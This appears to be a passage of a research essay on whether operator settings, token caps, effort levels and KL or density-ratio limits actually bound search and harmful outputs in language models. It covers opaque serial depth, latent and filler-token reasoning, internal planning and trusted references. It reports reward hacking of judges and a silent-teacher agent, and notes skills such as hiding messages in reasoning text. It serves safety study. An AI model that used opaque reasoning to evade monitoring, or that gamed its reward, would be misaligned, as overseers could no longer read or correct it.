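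Token counts partly address the objection that "max" may simply allow more tokens on a newer model. Artificial Analysis measured about 15,000 output tokens per task for GPT-5.6 Sol at "max", compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5, and no earlier model had matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score with so few tokens. It also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" while using fewer tokens, though comparisons between companies are rougher because each company divides text into tokens differently.

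These figures don't show what caused the improvement. A newer model may have a larger network, store more knowledge, propose better candidates or abandon bad ones sooner. Whatever the cause, the operator has to measure each effort level again after an upgrade, even if every setting keeps its name and value.

### What a hard cap limits

A hard cap reliably limits the number of written steps. A response of at most 8,000 tokens involves at most 8,000 forward passes in sequence, so if the network has 100 layers, no chain of computation in that response can be longer than 800,000 layers. A problem that needs a longer chain cannot be solved within that response, however well the model is trained.

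Few problems have a known minimum of this kind, because a better method often needs fewer steps. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to the calendar software introduced the bug, and checking whether a version contains it takes the model 100 tokens. If the model checks the versions in order from the oldest, an 8,000-token cap lets it check 80, and it finds the faulty change about 8% of the time. If it checks the middle version first and keeps halving the range, it always finds the change in ten checks, or 1,000 tokens. Training can move a model from the first method to the second, which the cap doesn't affect.

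P3 therefore holds only in a narrow sense for written reasoning. A hard cap limits how many steps the search can take, but how far each step advances depends on the model. An announced budget or an effort level doesn't reliably limit even the number of steps.

The cap must also cover the whole task. Anthropic points out that `max_tokens` applies to each request, while an agent's task may take many requests. An agent that makes 50 requests with a cap of 128,000 tokens each can write 6.4 million tokens, enough for 64,000 candidates of 100 tokens. If it can start other agents, their tokens add to this total. The harness can count tokens across the task and stop it at a fixed limit, but the operator has to set this up separately.

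Code that the model runs can search without using reasoning tokens. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run programs in a sandbox, and it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, including a maze solver. A program of a few hundred tokens can try a million routes, but a token cap covers only the program's text and any output the model reads back. To limit the search itself, operators need a separate cap on processor time in the sandbox.

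## What a model can compute without writing its reasoning down

An operator can switch written reasoning off, for example by choosing an effort level of "none" and asking for an immediate answer. The model still runs one forward pass for each token of the answer, and the operator has no setting that controls what happens inside that pass. P3, the premise that the settings limit all search within a single sample, therefore also depends on how much a network can compute between one token and the next.

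### Why a forward pass allows only a short chain of steps

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in layers. Each layer updates the numbers the network keeps for a token, called activations, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Results only move up through the layers, so layer 10 can't use something that layer 40 works out. To make that result available to the earlier layers, the model has to write it as a token, which the next forward pass reads from the first layer on. The software also stores the activations of earlier tokens, but a later pass can read a result from layer 40 only at layer 41, so this memory doesn't allow a longer chain of computing steps.

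A longer prompt gives the network more numbers to work on at once but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a forward pass as a circuit whose width grows with the input and whose depth is fixed. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any such circuit can reach on it, and proves that no transformer can exceed that ceiling in a fixed number of passes, however it is trained.

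In the main test case, the model gets a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the object's final orientation. It can solve this by writing down the orientation after each rotation. Without writing, it can do no better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This limit depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about shallow circuits.

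Small transformers that learned to write the intermediate orientations solved every list, up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Other networks learned the task without writing the steps, although their training data included the correct orientation after every rotation. With two layers they could follow about 8 rotations, with four about 30, and with eight about 110.

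The number of rotations a network can combine rises faster than its number of layers, probably because it can group the rotations. Combining neighbours in pairs halves the list each time, so 128 rotations take seven rounds instead of 127 sequential steps. The layers limit the number of rounds, but training can find a grouping that fits more of the task into each round.

Training can also fail to find a shortcut. For another set of rotations, a shallow circuit can solve every list, yet the small networks reached only 25% on lists of 128 without writing. He and colleagues also gave the 60-orientation problem, in words, to Qwen3-32B, which has far more than eight layers. With its full reasoning, it solved 62% of lists with four rotations. With filler or nothing in place of the reasoning, it never exceeded 3%. The number of layers thus sets an upper limit on what a model can compute without writing,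 and a model may fall far short of that limit on a task it hasn't practised.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-5.2, on tasks such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. With any level of reasoning, the model was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew about linearly. Without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. The tasks also included finding the majority in a list, which a circuit of the kind He and colleagues study can do with a single gate, so too little depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

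### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a poor unit for comparing networks, because it is unclear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more precise measure at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between interpretable steps, such as written tokens. To calculate it, one has to

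1. write the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one;
2. mark the points that people can interpret, which for an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens;
3. find the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point, and count the operations on it.

Operations that can run at the same time count only once toward depth. Adding n numbers therefore has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

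Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights, adds up the four products and applies the same function. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
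- The output multiplies four inputs by weights and adds up the products. The depth is 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds.

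For Google's Gemma 3 models, with a context of T tokens, the bounds are as follows.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

In general, for a transformer with L layers and D numbers per token in each layer, the depth grows in proportion to

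L × (log T + log D).

The developer chooses L and D before training. The number of samples, the temperature and the effort level don't appear in the formula, and the context length barely affects the bound. An operator who cut the context of the largest Gemma 3 model from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 would lower the bound from 11,662 to 11,522.

A limit on depth restricts some kinds of search far more than others. Suppose a network could propose and score 1,024 repairs for the calendar bug in parallel. Picking the best would take only ten more steps, because comparing the scores in pairs halves the number of candidates each time. Those ten steps, out of the thousands available, would provide 10 bits of selection. Depth limits search much more tightly when each attempt builds on the last, such as revising a repair after working out why it fails. The number of candidates a pass could compare depends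 mainly on the network's width and on what it has learned, so a known depth doesn't put a useful ceiling on selection within the pass. This calculation shows only what the depth would permit, not whether any language model contains such a search.

### Which steps count as interpretable

The figure depends heavily on which points one marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the content of a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and what training rewarded at that point. They acknowledge that this still requires a good deal of judgement.

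*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaces that judgement with a rule that a developer can apply before training begins. Under the rule, tokens interrupt an opaque computation only if they are rooted in natural language, which has three requirements. First, the model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Second, the developer must not have added new outputs without a human meaning. Third, the developer must not have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

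Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change this measure of depth, even if it makes the reasoning text hard to read. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is informative.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow each step of the circuit to do more, namely any function of two 32-bit numbers. This lowers the figures. Gemma 3 1B comes out at 1,954 instead of 4,490, so values from the two versions are not comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, their approximation is

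depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300.

The researchers found no depth above 17,000 in open models that reason in writing. They can't check closed models but would be surprised to find one with a depth more than twice that. Depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the parameters the model uses for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and active parameters grow with its square root, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

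Two models don't fit the usual relation between depth and layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The routines work on 16 numbers and have no learned parameters, so they can't contain any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these steps as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3 uses a partly recurrent form of attention, and they take its extra depth more seriously, though not as seriously as the same depth from additional layers.

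### Designs that reason without readable text

In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results forward as activations instead of words. This can increase opaque serial depth far more than using a larger transformer would.

| Design | What carries the intermediate results | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Readable tokens | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer | Activations that go through the same layers k times | About k forward passes |
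| Continuous latent chain | The last layer's activations, which become the next input | One forward pass × number of latent steps |
| Abstract chain of thought | New tokens without a human meaning | One forward pass × number of such tokens, under Redwood's rule |
| Opaque memory | Activations stored from one request to the next | No limit from the architecture alone |

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model that can repeat a block of layers any number of times at run time. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to reason in an abstract vocabulary. A latent chain of 1,000 steps would multiply a model's depth by 1,000, an increase that would take ordinary transformers about 34 years if their depth grew 22% a year.

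The figure for Google's DiffusionGemma depends almost entirely on what counts as interpretable. The model starts with 256 random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which it is based.

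| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces the depth to about a third. Engels and colleagues also argue for the lower figure. When they restricted each vector to its eight most likely tokens, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. When they kept only tokens with a fairly high probability, most of those left were early guesses at the final text. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model as deep, because the vectors had no clear human meaning from the start of training. They doubt that methods for reading activations will work as well on larger models.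 Engels and colleagues have a similar reservation, because their result depends on details of this model's design and training.

Recurrence may already be in commercial use. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) describes the reaction to reports that GPT-6 Astra has a recurrent design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement and concludes that it rules out the worst fears. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were.

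### How much models achieve without written reasoning

A model's depth gives it room for computation, but only tests can show how well the model uses it. One measure is the no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. To estimate it, researchers typically record how long people take on each of many tasks, test the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate against human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

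Gould and colleagues estimated such horizons in *Think Fast* (2026), using data on models from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a later run of the same tasks on Astra, with a rough estimate of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics tasks alone. If these figures are right, Astra's horizon in 2026 was already about what Gould and colleagues had forecast for the end of the decade.

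The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. When a model rarely fails, the 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks in the set, and its position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A firm figure would require longer tasks.

Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several consecutive steps, such as looking up a chain of linked entries or solving puzzles. If Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, so a large increase in depth can't be the reason. Astra may store more knowledge or may have learned more efficient methods. Looping, if Astra uses it, could also help without adding depth. A looped network can use all its stored facts on every round, so it can look up one fact and then use it to look up another. An ordinary network can do this only if the second fact is stored in a later layer than the first.

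Developers can train a model to do more reasoning in a single forward pass. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during fine-tuning. The resulting model solved more than half of the GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues note that such training does not change the model's opaque serial depth.

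A model with a 30-minute horizon can finish tasks that take a person half an hour, but it may need only a few serial steps to do them. Adding up 500 receipts might take a person that long, while a circuit that adds them in pairs needs nine rounds of addition. People also spend much of their time on a task reading and remembering, which a network does in parallel.

The result also depends on how the test elicits the model's abilities. Sheffield and colleagues point out that models may not work out difficult answers silently by default, so simply asking for an immediate answer can understate what they can do. Extensive fine-tuning on the test tasks can overstate it, because the training may teach abilities that the deployed model lacks.

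Agents that can reason in writing and use tools have horizons of many hours, compared with Astra's 30 minutes, but this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the tasks differ and the agents can also run code and correct mistakes. Tests that hold the tasks constant are more informative. In one such test, He and colleagues let reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, then erased the text and asked for an answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, and the largest model retained the most accuracy. On AIME24, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. These models had learned to rely on written reasoning, so the test may understate what a model trained to answer directly could do.

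An operator who switches off written reasoning therefore removes a lot of the model's ability, at least on hard mathematics. How much remains depends on the model. On the tasks from *Think Fast*, Astra without written reasoning handles problems that take people 15 minutes or more.

### Filler tokens

Some models answer better when meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, come between the question and the answer. The extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't increase the number of sequential steps.

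In early tests, filler tokens, which carry no reasoning, did not help models that had not been specially trained to use them. Greenblatt later reported gains in several commercial models. With 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar effects in two large open models.

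| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Because the weights were open, Brauer and colleagues could convert the activations at the filler positions directly into tokens, much as Sandmann and colleagues did with the chess network. For a sum of two facts, the first number was most visible at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When they replaced the stored activations at 100 dots with those from a different question, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore hold results that the answer depends on.

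In the equations task, the intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, but were spread over more positions. This resembles a single pass with more room to compute, and it fits the theory of He and colleagues that filler should help only where the work can run in parallel. The equations are a chain of calculations, but the chain is short and fixed in length, so it fits within the model's layers.

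Some gains from filler don't come from additional computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested the effect of filler on 13 frontier models doing multiplication, multi-step arithmetic and counting variables in code. Many improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test, the gain persisted when the filler positions had no access to the question, so they can't have computed anything about it. Filler may sometimes help by shifting the network's attention. But lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from around 90% to near zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

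A hard cap on output tokens limits filler that a model generates itself, but not filler in the prompt. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could write its own filler when prompted with examples and instructions. In the attempts where it did so, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

### Plans that language models form before they write

There is also evidence of internal planning in language models, though it is weaker than in the chess and Sokoban networks. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for that word, the model wrote a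 different line that ended with "habit".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They use a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to a word or concept. A feature counts as part of a plan if it meets two conditions:

- It promotes a word that the model will write only later.
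- Suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one of those in between, and the later word never appears.

If a feature affects the later word only at the last moment, the model is improvising. The test excludes unclear cases, such as when the word already occurs in the prompt or when suppressing the feature makes the output nonsensical.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but Nainani and colleagues found no plan for the rhyme. Features for the sound of the words and for the idea of compulsion combined only at the last word, so a good line of verse doesn't prove that a model planned it.

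On short programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model wrote the comma after the list's name, it was already preparing the index "1", which refers to the second element. With the feature for "1" suppressed, it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing the feature for an upcoming "2" made the model write a wrong recursive formula instead of the correct one. The model also planned before instruction training, but it did worse on tasks that involved planning. This suggests the training improved an existing ability.

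These plans extend over a few words or symbols, and most concern a single choice. Haiku represented two rhymes at once, which resembles a search with two candidates, but the experiment doesn't show that the model scored them against each other, as a mesa-optimizer would. The test by Nainani and colleagues can't rule out more extensive search, because it only detects plans for particular words. A model might compare general approaches to a program without representing any word it will later write. Both models are also small or old by current standards, so it is still unknown whether a model like Astra compares many candidates inside a forward pass.

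## What would have to be fixed besides the operator's settings

Developers choose a model's architecture and training before operators choose any settings, so most repairs to the argument depend on developers. They could limit how far training moves the model from a trusted reference, keep each released version unchanged, and disclose how they trained the model. Operators can test the whole system at the settings they will use.

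### Ten nats of KL compared with 60,000 draws

P2 would hold if training could move a model only a short distance from a reference that people trust. Developers who limit this distance usually penalize or cap the KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Such a limit protects far less against rare disasters than a cap on n that allows the same divergence.

Suppose an output that deletes user data has a reference probability p of one in a billion, and training raises it to q. The smallest KL divergence that achieves this leaves the proportions among all other outputs unchanged:

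KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

At q = 0.5, the first term is 10.0 nats and the second is −0.35, for a total of about 9.7. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows q to reach 51.6%.

The divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 10 nats when n is about e¹¹, or 59,874. Best-of-n can raise the probability of the deletion by at most a factor of n, from 10⁻⁹ to just under 6 × 10⁻⁵. On 100,000 requests a day, the KL limit permits about 51,600 deletions, while best-of-59,874 permits about six.

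To guarantee the lower figure with a KL limit alone, a developer would have to set the limit at 0.0006 nats. Even best-of-2 can reach a KL of 0.19 nats, so hardly any useful training would fit under that limit. The 51.6% is a worst case, in which training uses all the KL it is allowed to make the deletion more likely, but a faulty scorer that ranks the deletion highest would reward training for doing this.

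### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The square-root law, under which the gain in reward grows no faster than √KL, assumes that extreme rewards are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show what can happen without that assumption. They treat the reward used in training as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a.

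Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which lifts the average reward by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / (reference probability of a reward above t)].

With c = 10 and a reference probability of 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000, 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, and the average reward rises by at least 10 each time. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the divergence approaches 10 nats instead of shrinking.

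A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change it, and the entire gain in reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the best policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. Because this result depends on the tail of the error, they tested the tail on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. One test on random tokens was ambiguous.

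A directed search for high-scoring text did not find a low-KL exploit either. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 points of reward. Kwa and colleagues could not search all possible texts, and both reward models are small by current standards. They also point out that low-KL exploits are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may never find this family.

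Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for a higher proxy score raises quality, because errors and quality are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. Even if quality and error are correlated, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises quality when they are jointly normal and quality varies more than error.

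The heavy-tailed example turns out much worse. True quality averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, but low-quality answers tend to get the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², about one answer in 400 has a proxy score above 20, and the average quality of those answers is only about 0.0025. Returning only those answers would be a form of quantilization, and no answer would become more than about 400 times as likely as it was under the reference. A limit on the density ratio therefore protects against disasters that the reference rarely produces, but ordinary quality can still fall almost to zero.

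### Limits on density ratios and chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence but less strict than the maximum density ratio. It is the average of the squared density ratio under the reference distribution, minus 1, so it grows large when a very rare output becomes much more likely. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, raising t from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats but raises chi-squared from about one million to 100 million.

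If the reward has standard deviation σ under the reference, a standard inequality gives

gain ≤ σ × √χ².

This also holds for heavy tails if σ is finite. For an event with reference probability p, it limits the new probability to about p + √(χ² × p). The table below applies three kinds of limit, each set at the value that best-of-59,874 can reach, to the deletion of user data.

| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest probability of the deletion | Cases in 100,000 requests |
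|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 10 nats | 51.6% | 51,600 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 29,936 | 0.55% | 547 |
| Maximum density ratio | 59,874 | 0.006% | 6 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond to Kwa and colleagues in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by limiting Rényi divergence, the family that connects these three measures. They prove that such a limit keeps the reward gain finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit does not. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward, stricter members of the family also kept the training reward closer to a gold reward than KL did.

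A developer can build a similar limit into the training penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared term to the usual KL penalty of strength β. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy raises the logarithm of an answer's density ratio by 1/β for each point of reward, so the ratio grows exponentially. Under the mixed penalty, the ratio plus its logarithm rises at that rate, so large ratios grow roughly linearly. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one is 1 or less. If rewards span a range R, the largest ratio is therefore at most 1 + R/β.

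With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this ceiling is 21, while the KL penalty alone allows a ratio of up to 485 million. At β = 0.001, the weak setting that Yue and colleagues tried, the ceilings are 1,001 and e¹⁰⁰⁰ respectively. These ceilings hold if training reaches the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the model and the data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the human comparisons cover well.

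Experiments on chi-squared penalties have given mixed results. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments where agents exploit a flawed reward, and chi-squared often preserved the true reward better than KL did. Penalizing changes in the situations an agent reaches also worked better than penalizing changes in its individual choices. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that a model trained for spatial reasoning did worse on several subtasks with a chi-squared penalty than with KL or no penalty. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, at which chi-squared restricts training much more than KL does, so chi-squared might have done better with a smaller coefficient.

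A stricter limit also restricts useful behaviour. If no outcome may become more than 1,000 times as likely, a disaster with a reference probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most one in a million. But a problem that the reference solves once in 100,000 attempts can be solved at most 1% of the time.

The limit is even harder to meet for long reasoning texts, since replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens made a typical answer 2²⁵⁰ times as likely. A developer could instead limit the ratio for kinds of outcome, such as "deletes user data", and ignore changes in wording. The developer would have to list these outcomes in advance, and the guarantee would not cover any outcome left off the list.

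### How developers limit drift in practice

Published recipes for training reasoning models often have no limit on drift, or one that moves. *DAPO* (2025), an openly documented training system, omits the KL penalty as unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning "can diverge significantly from the initial model". Separately, to avoid reward hacking, it uses a rule to check the final answer instead of a learned reward model. That reduces the worry about flawed scorers in mathematics, but it doesn't show an operator how far the model has moved.

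*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference model because it stabilizes training and preserves variety in the answers. When the penalty starts to dominate, the developer replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, and the penalty then measures drift only from that copy. If each stage between replacements can make an outcome ten times as likely, six stages can make it a million times as likely. A useful disclosure would therefore state how far the model has drifted from the original reference, even if the penalty now uses a later one.

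A fixed KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent exploitation of the scorer either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on rewards from a language-model judge. The researchers tried no penalty and four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Developers normally use KL(policy ‖ reference), which penalizes a policy for what it newly does but very little for what it stops doing. Suppose the reference model asks for confirmation before a risky command 10% of the time, and training removes this behavior entirely. If nothing else changes, the penalized divergence is only 0.1 nats, while the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a milder version of this in real training.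 Raising β drastically reduced the penalized divergence, but the opposite one fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large.

### Whether a trusted reference exists

All these limits are relative to a reference, so they protect users only if the reference is safe. One candidate is the behaviour of people who reliably avoid the disaster in question. No one can write that behaviour down as a distribution, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* acknowledges, so developers instead use a model that imitates human text.

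*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never delete a database, but the imitator does so one time in a million because its data cannot rule the action out. The imitator still matches the people very closely, and a policy identical to it passes any limit on KL divergence from the imitator. But the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

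Their main theorem concerns new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. No data can contradict this before the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, a policy can adopt this behaviour for a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because even after a lot of data there are still simple events that have never occurred.

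Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, because real networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators. They trained an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and capped its KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little.

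A language-model judge preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. Spreading the same total KL over a longer conversation did not make the silences rarer, so a low KL per token can be misleading.

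One proposal is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the people. The reference's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. No one knows how to compute such a reference for a language model, so the proposal has no experimental support yet.

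Model outputs in the pretraining data make the problem worse. Suppose people write a certain harmful instruction once in a billion texts, an earlier optimized model writes it in 1% of its outputs, and such outputs make up 1% of the new training data. A model that faithfully imitates this data then produces the instruction once in 10,000 texts, 100,000 times as often as people do. Training and selection could then raise its probability to 1.6%, even under a seemingly strict limit that lets them multiply it by at most 160 in total.

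Even Sheffield and colleagues, who propose stricter disclosure, accept the outputs of ordinary language models as pretraining material, because excluding them would rule out common forms of distillation. They do ask companies to disclose distillation from models with a high opaque serial depth, since the new model might inherit a skill such as hiding messages in its reasoning text.

A developer could avoid most model outputs by training only on text from before chatbots became common. That text still contains harmful human writing, and it has nothing about recent events or software, so a model trained on it would seldom produce a good answer to some current questions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that when good answers are poorly covered, every selection method loses at least ¼ × √C × ε in true reward in the worst case, where C measures how poorly the reference model covers good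 answers and ε is the scorer's typical error. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the minimum loss in that case is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A fixed model can therefore serve as a trusted reference at best for particular harms, when an evaluator has measured how often it produces them. I don't expect any model trained on today's internet to qualify as trusted in general.

### Keeping the model version fixed

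Operators can keep their measurements valid for longer by pinning the model version, which means requesting a version that the provider will not change. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-4o under a general name, which it moved to newer releases over time, and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. With a dated name, an effort level or a value of n keeps the effect it had when the operator tested it.

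Pinning the model version keeps the measured rate of harmful single draws valid, though it doesn't cap optimization. If an update raises that rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ceiling for best-of-16 at 100,000 requests a day rises from 1.6 harmful outputs a day to 160, even if the operator changes no settings.

The provider has to keep its promise not to change the model, and an operator who rents access can hardly check this. Detecting a harmful update with 95% confidence could take about 30,000 test samples, even with a perfect detector of harmful outputs. An operator who runs an open model can instead instantly compare a digital fingerprint of the weights.

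The pinned version must include the hidden instructions, sampling code, tools and rules for condensing long conversations as well as the weights, because changing any of them can change what the system does. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored differently with two different harnesses. A pinned model also keeps its known flaws, and when the provider eventually retires it, the operator has to measure everything again.

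### Testing the system at its deployed settings

A test of the complete system covers training, internal reasoning and selection together, so the operator doesn't need to know how much each contributes. The test has to use the same version, harness, tools, effort level and number of samples as the deployed system. Testing only the highest effort level isn't enough, because less effort doesn't always mean a lower score. Astra on the Standard harness scored twice as high at "none" as at "low".

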